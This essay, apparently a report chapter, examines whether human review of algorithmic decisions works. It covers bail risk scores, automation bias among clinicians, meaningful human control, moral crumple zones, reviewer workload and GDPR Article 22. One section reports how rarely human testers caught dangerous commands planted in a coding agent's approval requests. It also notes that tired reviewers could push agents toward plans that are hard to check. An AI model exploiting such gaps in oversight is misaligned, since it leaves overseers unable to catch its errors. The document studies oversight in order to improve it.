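More public attention doesn't seem to improve judges' decisions. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing a competitive election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain, with little change in misconduct. A recommendation can also change a decision without giving the judge any new information about the defendant. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, found that recommending leniency increased lenient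 bail decisions by 30 to 40 percent in marginal cases, and suggests that recommendations change the consequences judges face for certain decisions. If a released defendant commits a crime, the judge may be blamed for having gone against a recommendation to detain, but can point to the algorithm if it recommended release.

### Randomized trials of a risk score

Researchers in Dane County, Wisconsin, tested the Public Safety Assessment, the score that Kentucky uses, by randomly choosing which cases reached the judge with a score and a recommendation. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) reported from preliminary data that providing the score and recommendation had little overall effect on the judge's decisions. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024), Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues analyzed 1,891 first arrests from the same trial to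 test whether they made the decisions more accurate.

The judge made mistakes at the same rate with or without the machine's recommendation. The judge's decisions differed from the recommendation in about 30 percent of cases when the judge had not seen it, and in about 25 percent when the judge had. Following the recommendation alone would have led to worse decisions than the judge's, mainly because it would have required cash bail from more people who would have stayed out of trouble without it.

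How much worse the recommendation does than the judge depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. If the aim is to prevent violent crime, the data support the judge over the recommendation as long as demanding bail needlessly is at least 0.35 times as bad as releasing someone who then commits a violent crime. If the aim is to prevent missed court dates, demanding bail needlessly has to be at least 1.63 times as bad as releasing someone who then misses court. The data do not clearly support the recommendation at any ratio between 1:100 and 100:1.

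The researchers also gave the facts behind each score to Llama 3, a language model from 2024, and it too was harsher and less accurate than the judge. Because Llama 3 is an early model and had only a short list of facts, this result is not a good estimate of what current models could do with a full file.

These results don't necessarily conflict with the findings of Angelova and colleagues, because the two studies measure different things. Angelova and colleagues have the algorithm release exactly as many people as the judge, so they test whether it ranks defendants by risk better than the judge does. The Wisconsin analysis tests the recommendation as the county used it, including the cutoff at which it switches from release to bail. An algorithm can rank people well and still recommend bail far too often. A county could fix that by moving the cutoff, without involving a judge in each case.

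The local setting also matters, as a trial in Utah shows. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) analyzes this randomized trial of the same assessment, with 9,855 cases. Here the judges were harsher than the recommendation. When they were not shown it, they demanded cash bail where it would have advised against doing so in 52.7 percent of all cases. When they were shown it, they did so in 46.1 percent. Whether this improved their decisions depends on how much harm a bail demand does in itself. The more harm someone thinks it does, the stronger the case for showing judges the score.

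So the same score led to recommendations that were stricter than the judge's decisions in one state and more lenient in another, because the states had different rules for turning it into a recommendation. *Man and Machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, concludes that such aids have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. If judges mostly decide as they would have without the score, then neither the score nor a requirement that a judge review it changes much.

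### When reviewers follow the machine too readily

The judges in the mid-Atlantic city departed from the algorithm too often or in the wrong cases. Experiments on automation bias show the opposite failure, in which people rely too much on the machine. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion. They were shown suggestions that they believed came from a new AI, but the researchers had chosen them. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

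Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8 percent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the share fell from 82.3 to 45.5 percent. The experts therefore corrected more than twice the share of wrong suggestions, but still missed over half. If they reviewed a machine with a 5 percent error rate, they would reduce errors only if they wrongly changed fewer than 2.4 percent of its correct ratings. For the inexperienced radiologists, the limit would be about 1 percent.

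A fake AI that is wrong in 12 of 40 cases is not much like a real product, and readers may become more careful once they notice its mistakes. Agarwal and colleagues' radiologists, who saw probabilities instead of a single suggested rating, gave the AI's predictions too little weight. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that automation bias persists with new AI tools but appears to vary with the task, the interface and whether people are accountable. The effect of time pressure is unclear, according to *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of the bias among pathologists.

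Experiments with language models show a trade-off between accepting good advice and rejecting bad advice. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), the accuracy of 46 physicians rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent with a model's help. The gain was smaller in a 2024 trial of 50 physicians, described in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*. Access to a model raised their median score from 74 to 76 percent, although the model alone did much better.

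But the 46 physicians were less able to resist the model when it cited a source that supported its answer. Of those who had first answered wrongly, 34 percent switched to the model's correct answer when it came without a supporting citation, and 77 percent when it came with one. Of those who had first answered correctly, 92 percent stood firm against a wrong answer without a citation, but only 35 percent against a wrong answer with one. Citations were therefore associated with a lower f, because physicians rejected less correct advice, and a lower c, because they rejected less wrong advice. That trade-off is good if the model is nearly always right, but bad for a hospital that employs the physicians specifically to catch the model's mistakes.

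### Explanations and training

There is only weak evidence that reviewers who can read a machine's reasons will notice when those reasons are bad, as legislators often hope. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomized study by Jabbour and colleagues in which a systematically biased AI made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate, and pictures explaining its output did not remove the effect. It also mentions a study by Umerenkov and colleagues in which explanations written by a language model made physicians agree with its diagnoses more often, although the explanations contained errors.

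*Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites research suggesting that explanations reduce overreliance on a machine if checking its answer is easy compared with doing the task alone, and can otherwise increase it. For example, an explanation based on a defendant's three prior convictions is easy to check against the record, but a radiologist told that a scan has a suspicious texture has to read the scan again. The paper also notes that people rely on the machine less if they have to decide before seeing its recommendation.

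This may explain why the 2026 meta-analysis links explanations to larger gains. In most experiments where the AI is stronger, people do better by accepting more of its answers, right or wrong. An explanation that merely persuades them will raise their scores while making them worse at spotting errors. To learn whether explanations help reviewers, researchers have to separately count the cases where the machine was wrong.

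"Training" can mean years of professional education or a short course on the tool. Professional training helps somewhat, as the mammogram experiment showed. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a small breast-imaging simulation, also found that residents with more radiology training were much less prone to automation bias. There is less evidence that courses on the tool help. Agarwal and colleagues taught their radiologists how the AI worked, showed them 50 examples of its output and made them pass a comprehension test, but the radiologists still did badly at combining its estimates with their own. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that some recent work suggests larger benefits when doctors also receive training in AI, but a larger average benefit doesn't necessarily mean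 that they catch more errors.

### The argument from better outcomes

If a machine decides better alone than with a reviewer, a law that requires the reviewer makes some people worse off. In the city that Angelova and colleagues studied, judges' discretion meant that about 24 more people in every 1,000 released missed court or were arrested again. Alternatively, the city could have used the algorithm to release more defendants without raising the rate of misconduct, which would have spared some of them months in jail. In a hospital, the requirement would mean that some patients died because a doctor moved someone else ahead of them.

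Human judgment can still have value under this argument, but anyone who wants a human involved for a reason other than accuracy, such as respect or answerability, has to say how many extra mistakes that is worth. Most of the disagreement is about cases between two extremes, since few defenders of a human requirement would let a thousand patients die for it, and few of their opponents would automate criminal trials to prevent one missed court date.

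The argument depends on the machine making better decisions than its reviewers, and the evidence for that varies. The evidence is good for ranking defendants by risk in one American city, but in Wisconsin the score's recommendation did worse than the judge. Where people are better at the task, as with the pictures of birds, the same reasoning supports requiring a person.

### Rare cases and repeated errors

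Defenders of human review reply that people are needed most in cases that an average can obscure. A program may be wrong 2 percent of the time overall but 60 percent of the time for the few patients whose condition was missing from its training data. For those patients, a reviewer who wrongly changes 3 percent of correct rankings would need to fix only 2 percent of the program's errors to offset the new ones. The same reviewer should leave other patients' rankings alone. Average accuracy in experiments is weak evidence about these cases, because the experiments include few such patients.

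The reply is sound, but it supports reviewing only unusual cases, and a person or program must first identify them. Doctors may not have seen the rare condition either, though they can reason about it from general medical knowledge. That used to be a clear advantage over machines, but it is smaller over language models, which are trained on a great deal of medical text, than over a program trained only on one hospital's records.

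A machine can also repeat the same mistake thousands of times. A biased program harms the same kind of defendant in every courtroom that uses it, so they can't escape the bias by getting a different judge, as they might if only one judge were biased. Similarly, everyone MIDAS wrongly accused of fraud faced the same faulty process. The break-even formula doesn't account for this repetition, because a thousand identical errors count the same in it as a thousand unrelated ones.

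It doesn't follow that someone should approve each decision. A caseworker who sees a dozen files a day may notice that one looks odd without realizing that ten thousand others are odd in the same way. An auditor who compares outcomes across the whole state is much more likely to find the pattern, and the agency can then fix the program for everyone. Individual reviewers don't reliably correct such errors either. In Jabbour's study, clinicians followed a biased AI and made the same errors it did. Reviewers help if they compare what they find and can get the system switched off.

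### What only the human knows

People often know things that the machine does not. In an example from Crootof and colleagues, a doctor knows that the patient refuses blood transfusions. The radiologists who saw the clinical history did better because of it, and the best 10 percent of the judges beat the algorithm by using facts it lacked.

But extra information doesn't always improve decisions. Most of the judges also had facts that the algorithm lacked, and those facts made their decisions worse. Another option is to give the machine the information. Agarwal and colleagues say that privacy law and practical difficulties had kept clinical histories out of the AI's training data, but a language model can now read such notes directly. That leaves information nobody has written down, such as a defendant's explanation at a hearing that she missed her last court date because she was in labor,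 or something a frightened patient tells a nurse but wouldn't type into a form. The bail judges had little chance to learn such things. They generally decided from a written report before the hearing, and at the hearing itself, which lasted less than five minutes, they typically asked the defendant nothing. In Utah there was no hearing. A judge who reads the same file as the program has little to add, so the argument from extra information supports human decisions mainly where the human talks to the person affected.

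### Tests that are narrower than the decision

The experiments can also mislead by scoring people on only part of their job. Agarwal and colleagues measured agreement with a panel of specialists, not whether patients recovered. Angelova and colleagues had less of this problem, because the law in the city they studied allowed bail judges to consider only the risk of misconduct. They point out that judges may pursue several aims at sentencing, which makes a similar comparison with an algorithm much harder. A judge who gives a shorter sentence than a risk score suggests may have judged the risk correctly but thought the offender deserved less.

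Even in bail cases, a judge needs to know what difference bail would make, whereas a risk score predicts what a defendant will do if released without it, as Imai and colleagues observe. Two defendants may each have a 40 percent chance of being arrested again if released without bail. Requiring bail might prevent a crime by one and cause a crime by the other, perhaps because he lost his job during a week in jail. A judge who requires bail only from the first does better than one who follows the score and treats them alike.

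This doesn't show that judges can tell the two defendants apart, and a better program might also be able to. Narrow tests can favor judges too, since a test that ignored the harm of jail would make a judge who jailed too many people look better. Vaccaro and colleagues argue more broadly that the tasks researchers choose may not resemble how people use AI at work. Before a court can measure whether its judges improve on a program, it has to decide what counts as a mistake, including how many needless nights in jail are as bad as one crime that bail would have prevented.

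## When is a human check more than a formality?

A hospital can put a doctor in the loop by adding an "approve" button to its program, but the button doesn't give the doctor control over the program's rankings. Diplomats and campaigners who wanted to restrict autonomous weapons in the 2010s faced the same problem. They called for "meaningful human control", or enough control to make people morally responsible for what a system does. Several governments endorsed the phrase before anyone had worked out exactly what it required.

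### Tracking and tracing

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven proposed two necessary conditions for such control, which they call tracking and tracing. They adapted both from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's 1998 theory of what makes people responsible for their everyday actions, in which responsibility requires "guidance control". People have guidance control over an action if the process that leads them to act responds to reasons and is their own.

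Someone with severe agoraphobia may know that she ought to go out and help a person in the street, and still stay indoors. Her phobia doesn't respond to reasons, so she has an excuse. A brainwashed person may respond to reasons, but they are somebody else's reasons. By contrast, someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin has chosen to rely on the coin and can't blame it for the result.

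Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a machine as part of the process through which people act, and they recast responsiveness to reasons as a condition called tracking. A system meets this condition if its behavior varies with the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people, and with the facts that matter to those reasons. The term comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, in which you know something only if you would not have believed it had it been false. Good results are therefore not enough, because tracking also depends on what the system would have done if the facts had been different. One image classifier learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies by detecting snow, which was in the background of most of the wolf pictures, so it would have labeled a husky in the snow a wolf.

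The hospital's program had a similar fault, because it ranked patients by how earlier patients had fared after intensive care, not by how badly a patient needed it. It would have put the woman with asthma near the bottom of the list however ill she was.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven turn the ownership condition into a condition they call tracing. At least one person who helps to design or use the system must be in a position to understand what it can do, what effects it may have, and that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects. Philosophers already use the idea of tracing for drunk drivers, who may be unable to control the car when they crash but are responsible because they chose to drink when they knew they would drive. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend the idea to cases that involve several people. If a pilot can't avoid a collision because of how the cockpit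 works, the responsibility may lie with the engineers who designed it, or with the pilot for not checking the equipment before takeoff. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven infer that designers have a duty to make such checks possible.

### Control without approval

Suppose the hospital repairs the program, tests it on patients with medical conditions that are rare in its records, and uses it only for the kinds of patient it handled well. The medical director studies the results, knows the program's weaknesses and accepts that she is accountable for what it does. The program can then meet both conditions even though nobody approves individual rankings.

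Now suppose the hospital keeps the faulty program, but an emergency doctor approves every list after seeing only names and scores. The program still fails the tracking condition, because the doctor cannot tell that it is responding to the wrong thing. It may also fail the tracing condition. The developers know that the program is unreliable for some patients but expect the doctor to catch its mistakes. The doctor accepts responsibility for the list but thinks the program is more reliable than it is. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe the same division between programmers and military commanders, and conclude that it creates a responsibility gap.

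Approving each decision is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for meaningful human control as they define it. They disagree with Asaro, who wants a person to decide on each attack shortly before it happens. They have more sympathy for Mark Roorda, who argues that commanders keep control of an autonomous weapon if they follow NATO's targeting procedures when deciding where to send it. But they doubt that procedures are enough, because a commander who is ordered to make the necessary judgments may still be unable to make them. The commander would have to judge how accurate the weapon is, whether civilians may be nearby, whether the staff could switch the weapon off at once and whether the enemy could tamper with its software.

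People can also gain control over a machine by changing its surroundings. For example, a driverless car that can't deal safely with cyclists may be under meaningful human control in a lane that cyclists can't enter.

Meaningful human control does not guarantee that a system does good. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack has meaningful control over it and is guilty for that reason. Such control also does not rule out mistakes, since Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven leave us to decide how reliable a system must be for a particular purpose.

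### Whose reasons count

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require a system to track human reasons, but they don't specify whose. They say this depends on the setting. A driverless car, for example, should follow the traffic laws, not its owner's private interpretation of them. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) argues that what counts as meaningful control depends on whose reasons the system should track. For instance, a program might do exactly what its user asks and still defeat the purposes of the hospital that bought it.

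Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, tries to resolve an ambiguity about which kind of reasons matter. A motivating reason moves someone to act, while a normative reason actually counts in favor of the act. A hospital director who cares only about money has a motivating reason to put expensive patients last, but that may not justify doing so. One view is that only normative reasons count, so a program that served the director's greed would not be under meaningful human control. The weapon in the commander's unlawful attack would not be either, although it seems odd to say that the commander lacked control of a weapon that did exactly what the commander wanted.

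*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* raises another difficulty. If everyone has a reason to provide a treatment because it would save a life, a program that responds to this fact is not tracking any particular person's reasons, so we can't use tracking to identify who is responsible. That is true of tracking alone, but Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven have a separate condition, tracing, for identifying a responsible person.

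Tracing also has a weakness. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven clearly want someone who can prevent harm, but the condition as worded could be met by a software tester who understands the program completely and feels responsible for it, yet has no power to stop managers from releasing it. Luciano Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues later proposed four properties that engineers can design for. One is that people's responsibility should match their ability and authority to control the system. Another is an explicit description of the circumstances in which the system may morally operate. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026), a study of partly automated driving, explains that when a system leaves those circumstances, control and responsibility should pass properly to a person.

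*Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026) treats meaningful human control as a property of the whole system of people and machines, from design and training to later review. This is the most useful version for a hospital because it covers how the program is tested, bought and supervised, as well as the person operating it. The public may still focus on that person when something goes wrong.

### The moral crumple zone

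Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that human operators can absorb the blame when an automated system fails, even if they had little control over the failure. In this account, they protect the technology, whereas a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash.

In 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors of an Air France jet over the Atlantic and the autopilot disconnected. One pilot pulled the nose up, which stalled the plane, and all 228 people on board died. The pilots could have recovered by pointing the nose down, and Elish thinks they should have had enough knowledge and time to do so. But the cockpit made it hard to tell what was happening. Neither pilot could feel through the controls what the other was doing. When the plane's angle became extreme, the computer rejected the reading as invalid and the stall warning stopped. It started again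 whenever a pilot began to correct the mistake. Airbus already knew that the sensors could ice up and had begun to replace them on other planes. The official French report described a combination of causes, including insufficient training, but American news coverage focused on the pilots.

Elish traces part of the problem to how regulators certify autopilots. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If it does and the handover still goes badly, the failure counts as the pilot's.

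People in a moral crumple zone may still have done something wrong. In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while its safety driver was looking down. The car's software had failed to recognize the pedestrian. The automatic brakes that Volvo built into the car would probably have prevented the collision, but they were disabled when Uber's software was driving. Within days, the local police chief said Uber was probably not at fault and did not rule out charges against the driver. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, and prosecutors never charged Uber. The driver should have been watching the road, but anyone who designs a car to depend on a bored person's attention should expect that person to look away.

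Operators don't always get the blame. In the 1980s, the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine gave several patients massive overdoses while its display indicated that it had delivered no dose. By the time the accidents became public, nearly two years after the first overdose, investigators had blamed the manufacturer. Elish concludes that moral crumple zones are most likely to form immediately after a highly publicized accident. A doctor who has signed a bad ranking is vulnerable to blame at that point, because the signature is easy to find and the fault in the program may take months to identify.

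### Choices and felt responsibility

Designers can reduce mistakes by letting operators choose only from options that the software classifies as safe. Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) tested how this affects operators' sense of responsibility in *Don't blame me*. Their 274 participants supervised a simulated delivery drone in ten 40-second videos. In each video, the drone ran into a problem, such as bad weather, and the participant had up to seven seconds to choose one of six actions or reject them all. Depending on the group, an AI system left six, four, two or one of the actions available and grayed out the rest. The correct action was always available in the first nine videos, but in the last one every action led to a crash.

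Participants then rated their moral responsibility on a seven-point scale. Those with only one available action felt less responsible than those with two, four or six, and the difference across the groups was significant (H = 98.87, p < 0.001, rank-based test). They also felt that they knew less and had done less to cause the crash. The groups with two, four and six actions did not differ significantly. Ratings of the developer's responsibility were similar in every group, so participants who felt less responsible did not hold the developer more responsible.

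People made better decisions with one available action than with more, but reducing the number of actions from six to two did not make their decisions significantly more accurate. The software therefore improved performance only when it left people a single action to accept or reject. Participants rejected all the available actions in fewer than 2 percent of decisions.

Faas and colleagues conclude that designers can remove bad options without reducing people's sense of responsibility, as long as a meaningful choice remains. They warn against offering pseudo-choices, which can't affect the outcome. In their last video, nobody could have prevented the crash, yet participants who had several useless actions to choose from felt more responsible afterward than those who had one. People can evidently feel responsible for something they couldn't control, so a company could make its operators blame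 themselves by giving them more useless options. The participants were amateurs and no real drone was at stake, so professionals might react differently.

### What a reviewer needs

A reviewer who is meant to catch mistakes needs information beyond the machine's own output. During the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, the control room had no direct gauge for an important supply of cooling water. The operators inferred the level from another tank, which was full, and shut off pumps they should have left running. An emergency doctor who sees only patients' names and a program's scores also lacks the information needed to catch mistakes. The patients' charts would help if someone other than the program had written them.

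Competence is harder to preserve, because people lose skills when a machine does the work for them. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called this an irony of automation in 1983. As the machine improves, its operators get less practice and are less prepared for the rare emergency when they are needed. Two of the three Air France pilots had spent most of their flying hours monitoring automated aircraft. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that reviewers regularly do the underlying task without AI. At the hospital, doctors would sometimes rank patients themselves, even if the program would do it slightly better.

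A reviewer also needs the authority to change the result. As Bauer (2026) notes in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that a person be able to override a high-risk system, not just be present.

Reviewers who have formal authority to overrule a machine are unlikely to use it if they will suffer for doing so. If a hospital asks doctors to justify every change to the machine's ranking but never asks them to justify an approval, they will learn to approve. A caseworker whose bonus depends on the number of files closed has a similar incentive. Mitchell and colleagues suggest removing such targets and not assigning reviews to anyone who benefits when the machine's output is approved.

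All of this takes time. Suppose an agency's program makes 10,000 decisions a day, and a reviewer needs five minutes to read a file and form a view of it. Reviewing every file would take about 833 hours a day. If each reviewer works seven hours a day without a pause, the agency needs about 119 of them, plus others to cover holidays and illness. With only 12 reviewers, each file gets about 30 seconds. Reporters and researchers have described reviews this short or shorter in health insurance and military targeting.

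Staying alert is a problem even at the agency with 119 reviewers, where each one reads 84 files a day. If the program is wrong in 2 percent of cases, a reviewer sees fewer than two mistakes a day and has to read dozens of files without mistakes to find each one.

### Approving the work of AI agents

AI agents ask for approval even more often. A programming agent may ask its user for permission dozens or hundreds of times a day, for instance before running a command or changing a file. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of the company's programming agent approved 97 percent of these requests.

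A high approval rate doesn't prove that people were careless, since most of the commands were probably safe. To test how carefully people check commands, the company paid 1,053 professional testers to work with the agent. Once in each session, it replaced the text of a request with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. Testers refused about 17 percent of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but only about 5 percent of those that came after 50 or more requests.

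An automated classifier blocked 89.0 percent of the same dangerous commands. The testers caught six of the 116 it missed, so having a person review everything the classifier let through would have raised the share caught to 89.6 percent.

Anthropic published these figures to justify a change to its own product, which made the classifier the default instead of requests for approval. The testers were not working on their own code and might have been more careful if they had been. The comparison also leaves out harmless commands that the classifier blocks by mistake, which any break-even calculation should include. But closing a gap of 75 percentage points would take a very large increase in care, and the decline over a session is consistent with people getting tired of approving things. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to working systems themselves.

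Users were much more critical when the agent showed them a plan for a whole task, rejecting 39 percent of plans. This may be partly because a plan depends on what the user wants, so there is more to disagree with than in a single command. The result still supports one of Mitchell and colleagues' suggestions, to group an agent's related actions so that a person can judge them together. They also recommend breaks and rotating people between tasks.

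Mitchell and colleagues worry that tired reviewers could make later versions of an agent worse. Developers often train and evaluate agents using people's reactions, including their approvals. If reviewers approve whatever is short and confident, training will favor such plans over ones that help a reviewer find mistakes. Critics reply that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues answer that a search engine gives users a document to evaluate, while an agent asks them to authorize one action after another as its plan unfolds. They add that agents are changing faster than people can adjust.

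### Justifying a system before using it

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 policies. Some restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine, others emphasize that officials must have discretion over the outcome, and others call for "meaningful" human involvement. An agency could avoid a restriction on "solely" automated decisions by hiring a clerk to approve them. A requirement for discretion is harder to satisfy, but officials may use their discretion badly, as most of the bail judges who overrode their algorithm did.

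Green finds that people mostly can't do what policies requiring human oversight of algorithms expect of them. Green also finds that these policies help agencies adopt faulty algorithms, and let both agencies and vendors avoid accountability for the harm, by making it look as if someone is keeping the algorithm in check. For example, a legislature that would have rejected an algorithm as too unreliable to decide who gets housing assistance may accept it once a caseworker has to sign each refusal, even if nobody has checked whether caseworkers notice the algorithm's mistakes.

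Green would therefore make institutions responsible for oversight. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all, and produce evidence that any human oversight it proposes would work. The public would then have to review and approve this justification through a democratic process before the agency could use the algorithm. The housing agency would have to show, for example, what share of the program's mistakes its caseworkers catch and how many of its correct decisions they overturn. If it couldn't, it would have to find another safeguard or do without the program.

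This rightly puts the burden of proof on the agency, which can run the experiment when the applicants can't. But public approval takes time, during which applicants may be stuck with a worse process, and a majority may approve a program that mainly harms a minority. The evidence can also go out of date, so the agency would have to repeat the test whenever the program changes. Lawmakers in the United States still tend to prefer the simpler requirement of a human in the loop. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) describes this as quickly becoming the default safeguard for government AI.

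### Audits, samples, test cases and appeals

Instead of reviewing every decision, an agency could review a random sample. If it checked 500 of its 10,000 daily decisions for five minutes each, it would need six reviewers instead of 119. With an error rate of 2 percent, the sample would contain about ten mistakes a day, enough for the agency to notice within about a week if the program suddenly got much worse. But about 190 other people a day would receive wrong decisions that nobody reviewed. Random samples also reveal little about problems that affect few people. If the program mishandled 20 applicants a day who shared some unusual circumstance, the sample would include only one of them on average. The agency could review more cases of that kind, but only if it knew which kind to look for.

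Auditors can look for such patterns across months of decisions. When the machine is an agent, they can also compare what it reported doing with the record of its actions. But both checks happen too late to undo harm such as an eviction.

An agency can test its reviewers by planting files with known errors among the real ones and counting how many they catch. Airport security similarly projects images of imaginary weapons onto X-rays of real luggage. Planted files give a direct estimate of the share of errors that reviewers correct, which is otherwise hard to measure because nobody knows about the errors that everyone missed. They work better for judging a team than one person, because if a reviewer catches 10 of 20 planted errors, the true rate could easily be anywhere from 27 to 73 percent. The tests also take reviewers' time and are a form of surveillance. Mitchell and colleagues warn that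 employers may use the results to rate workers, and that people who know what is being measured may try to improve their scores instead of their reviews. Reviewers might get good at spotting planted errors that look nothing like the program's real ones.

Appeals direct human attention to people who think the decision was wrong. If the program refuses 2,000 applicants a day and 5 percent of them appeal, about 14 reviewers could spend an hour on each appeal, 12 times as long as in the original plan. But the agency would be relying on applicants to know they had been wronged and to have the time and confidence to complain. Many of the people Michigan's MIDAS program accused of fraud never saw its questionnaires, and people can't appeal a decision they don't know about.

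An agency can combine these methods, which would probably protect applicants for housing assistance better than having 119 people read 84 files a day. A combination would do much less for the hospital's patients, because an audit or a sample might save patients next winter but would come too late for someone who needs a bed tonight. If the program is not reliable enough to rank patients without a check, the hospital has to pay for doctors with the time, charts and authority to check every list, or stop using the program.

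## What do laws on automated decisions require?

Laws differ in when they let people insist on human involvement. *The right to human decision*, a paper for the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, distinguishes a right to contest a machine's decision before a human reviewer, a right to opt out and have a human decide, and a right to have machines excluded from certain decisions.

Suppose Maria applies online for a loan of €9,000 and the lender's program refuses her. If she has a right to contest, she can ask an employee to review the refusal. If she has a right to opt out, she could have asked for an employee before the program decided. If the law excludes machines from such decisions, an employee had to decide, whatever Maria wanted.

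A right to contest an automated decision costs the lender least, because only some of the applicants it refuses will ask for a review, but it doesn't help those who don't ask. A right to opt out helps only people who know that a machine is about to decide. A ban on automated decisions protects everyone, but it is expensive, and an applicant who would rather not explain her finances to a stranger can't choose to have a machine decide.

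According to the ICML paper, the African Union, Canada, China, the European Union and the United States are among those that have endorsed a right to a human decision. But the paper counts ethics guidelines as well as laws, and some of these are not legally binding. For example, the White House's 2022 *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* recommended letting people opt out of automated systems, but did not give them a legal right to do so.

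In *From digital rights to international human rights* (2023), Shany argued that the right was well on its way to becoming a universal human right. An African Union convention that contains it had come into force that June. Shany also found that laws differed on which decisions the right covers, how much a human must do, and whether it bans automated decisions, lets people opt out of them or lets people appeal them. Huq had similarly complained in 2020 that no jurisdiction had defined the right precisely, though European courts have since clarified it.

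### From the French law of 1978 to Article 22

The European rule began in France, where the press reported in 1974 that the government planned to link its files on citizens through a single identity number. A data protection law followed in 1978, restricting the use of automated profiles in decisions that assess a person's conduct. Courts could not base such decisions on a profile at all, while officials and companies could use one only alongside other grounds. The law also let people learn and contest the reasoning behind automated results used against them.

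The European Union's 1995 Data Protection Directive extended a version of this rule to all member states. That version covered decisions based solely on automated processing that evaluated aspects of a person such as creditworthiness, reliability or performance at work. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) replaced the directive in May 2018. Its Article 22 gives people a right "not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way.

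The three exceptions allow a solely automated decision if it is necessary to enter into or perform a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorizes it, or if the person explicitly consents. When an organization relies on contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorizes automated decisions must include its own suitable safeguards. Stricter conditions apply to decisions based on especially sensitive data, such as health records.

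The EU's Court of Justice reads the "right not to be subject" to fully automated decisions in Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if the person never objects. Shany describes the right as an opt-out, which is how the phrase sounds. Where an exception for contract or consent allows a fully automated decision, the person has a right to contest it.

### When is a decision solely automated?

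If a lender has a clerk click "refuse" on every file the program rejects, the decision is still solely automated under Article 22. In guidelines finalized in 2018, Europe's data protection authorities said that an organization cannot avoid the rule by fabricating human involvement, and that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision.

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied this idea to Uber in 2023. Uber had deactivated several drivers' accounts after its software flagged them for fraud, and it argued that employees had reviewed the cases. The court held that Uber had not shown that the employees' involvement was much more than symbolic.

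A harder problem arises when one company produces a score and another acts on it. The Court of Justice ruled on such a case, SCHUFA, in December 2023. A lender had refused a German woman a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, the country's leading credit agency. When she asked SCHUFA how it had scored her, it gave her the score and a general outline of its method but kept the details secret. SCHUFA argued that it had made no decision, since only the lender could refuse the loan.

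The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make a contract. The court reasoned that there would otherwise be a gap in the law. The agency would owe the woman no explanation because it had not made the decision, and the lender could not give her one because it did not know how the agency had calculated the score.

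This ruling extends Article 22 to some decision support. A loan officer may be in the loop for the loan even though the score that largely determines the outcome is a solely automated decision by someone else. Baum and Laux test whether a decision could take effect without the person, but they acknowledge that this causal test does not establish whether a score legally counts as a decision.

### A loan refusal under the test

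Maria's lender buys a score from an agency, and the lender's program refuses anyone whose score is below a cutoff. The refusal is a decision, and it was solely automated because nobody looked at her application. Its effect is also serious enough, since the GDPR's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. The lender therefore needs one of the three exceptions.

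The lender would probably rely on the contract exception and say that it receives too many applications for its staff to read. Data protection authorities interpret "necessary" strictly and do not accept automation that is merely convenient when a less intrusive method would work. Consent is no easier to rely on, because it must be freely given, which is doubtful if Maria cannot get a loan from this lender without it.

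Suppose an employee makes the final decision. If he refuses every applicant below the cutoff without opening the file, the refusals are still solely automated. If he reads Maria's bank statements and can lend to her despite her score, the lender's refusal is no longer solely automated, but the agency's score may still count as a solely automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. The lender almost certainly does so if the employee lends to only 10 of every 1,000 applicants with scores below the cutoff. If he lends to 300 of them, the answer is much less clear, because the court set no percentage. In the SCHUFA case, the German court that referred the questions had found that a poor score almost always led to a refusal.

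Hiring someone to approve scores would solve the agency's problem only if that person could really assess Maria. The agency might instead persuade lenders to give the score less weight, which would bring the lenders' staff back into the decision but not necessarily improve it.

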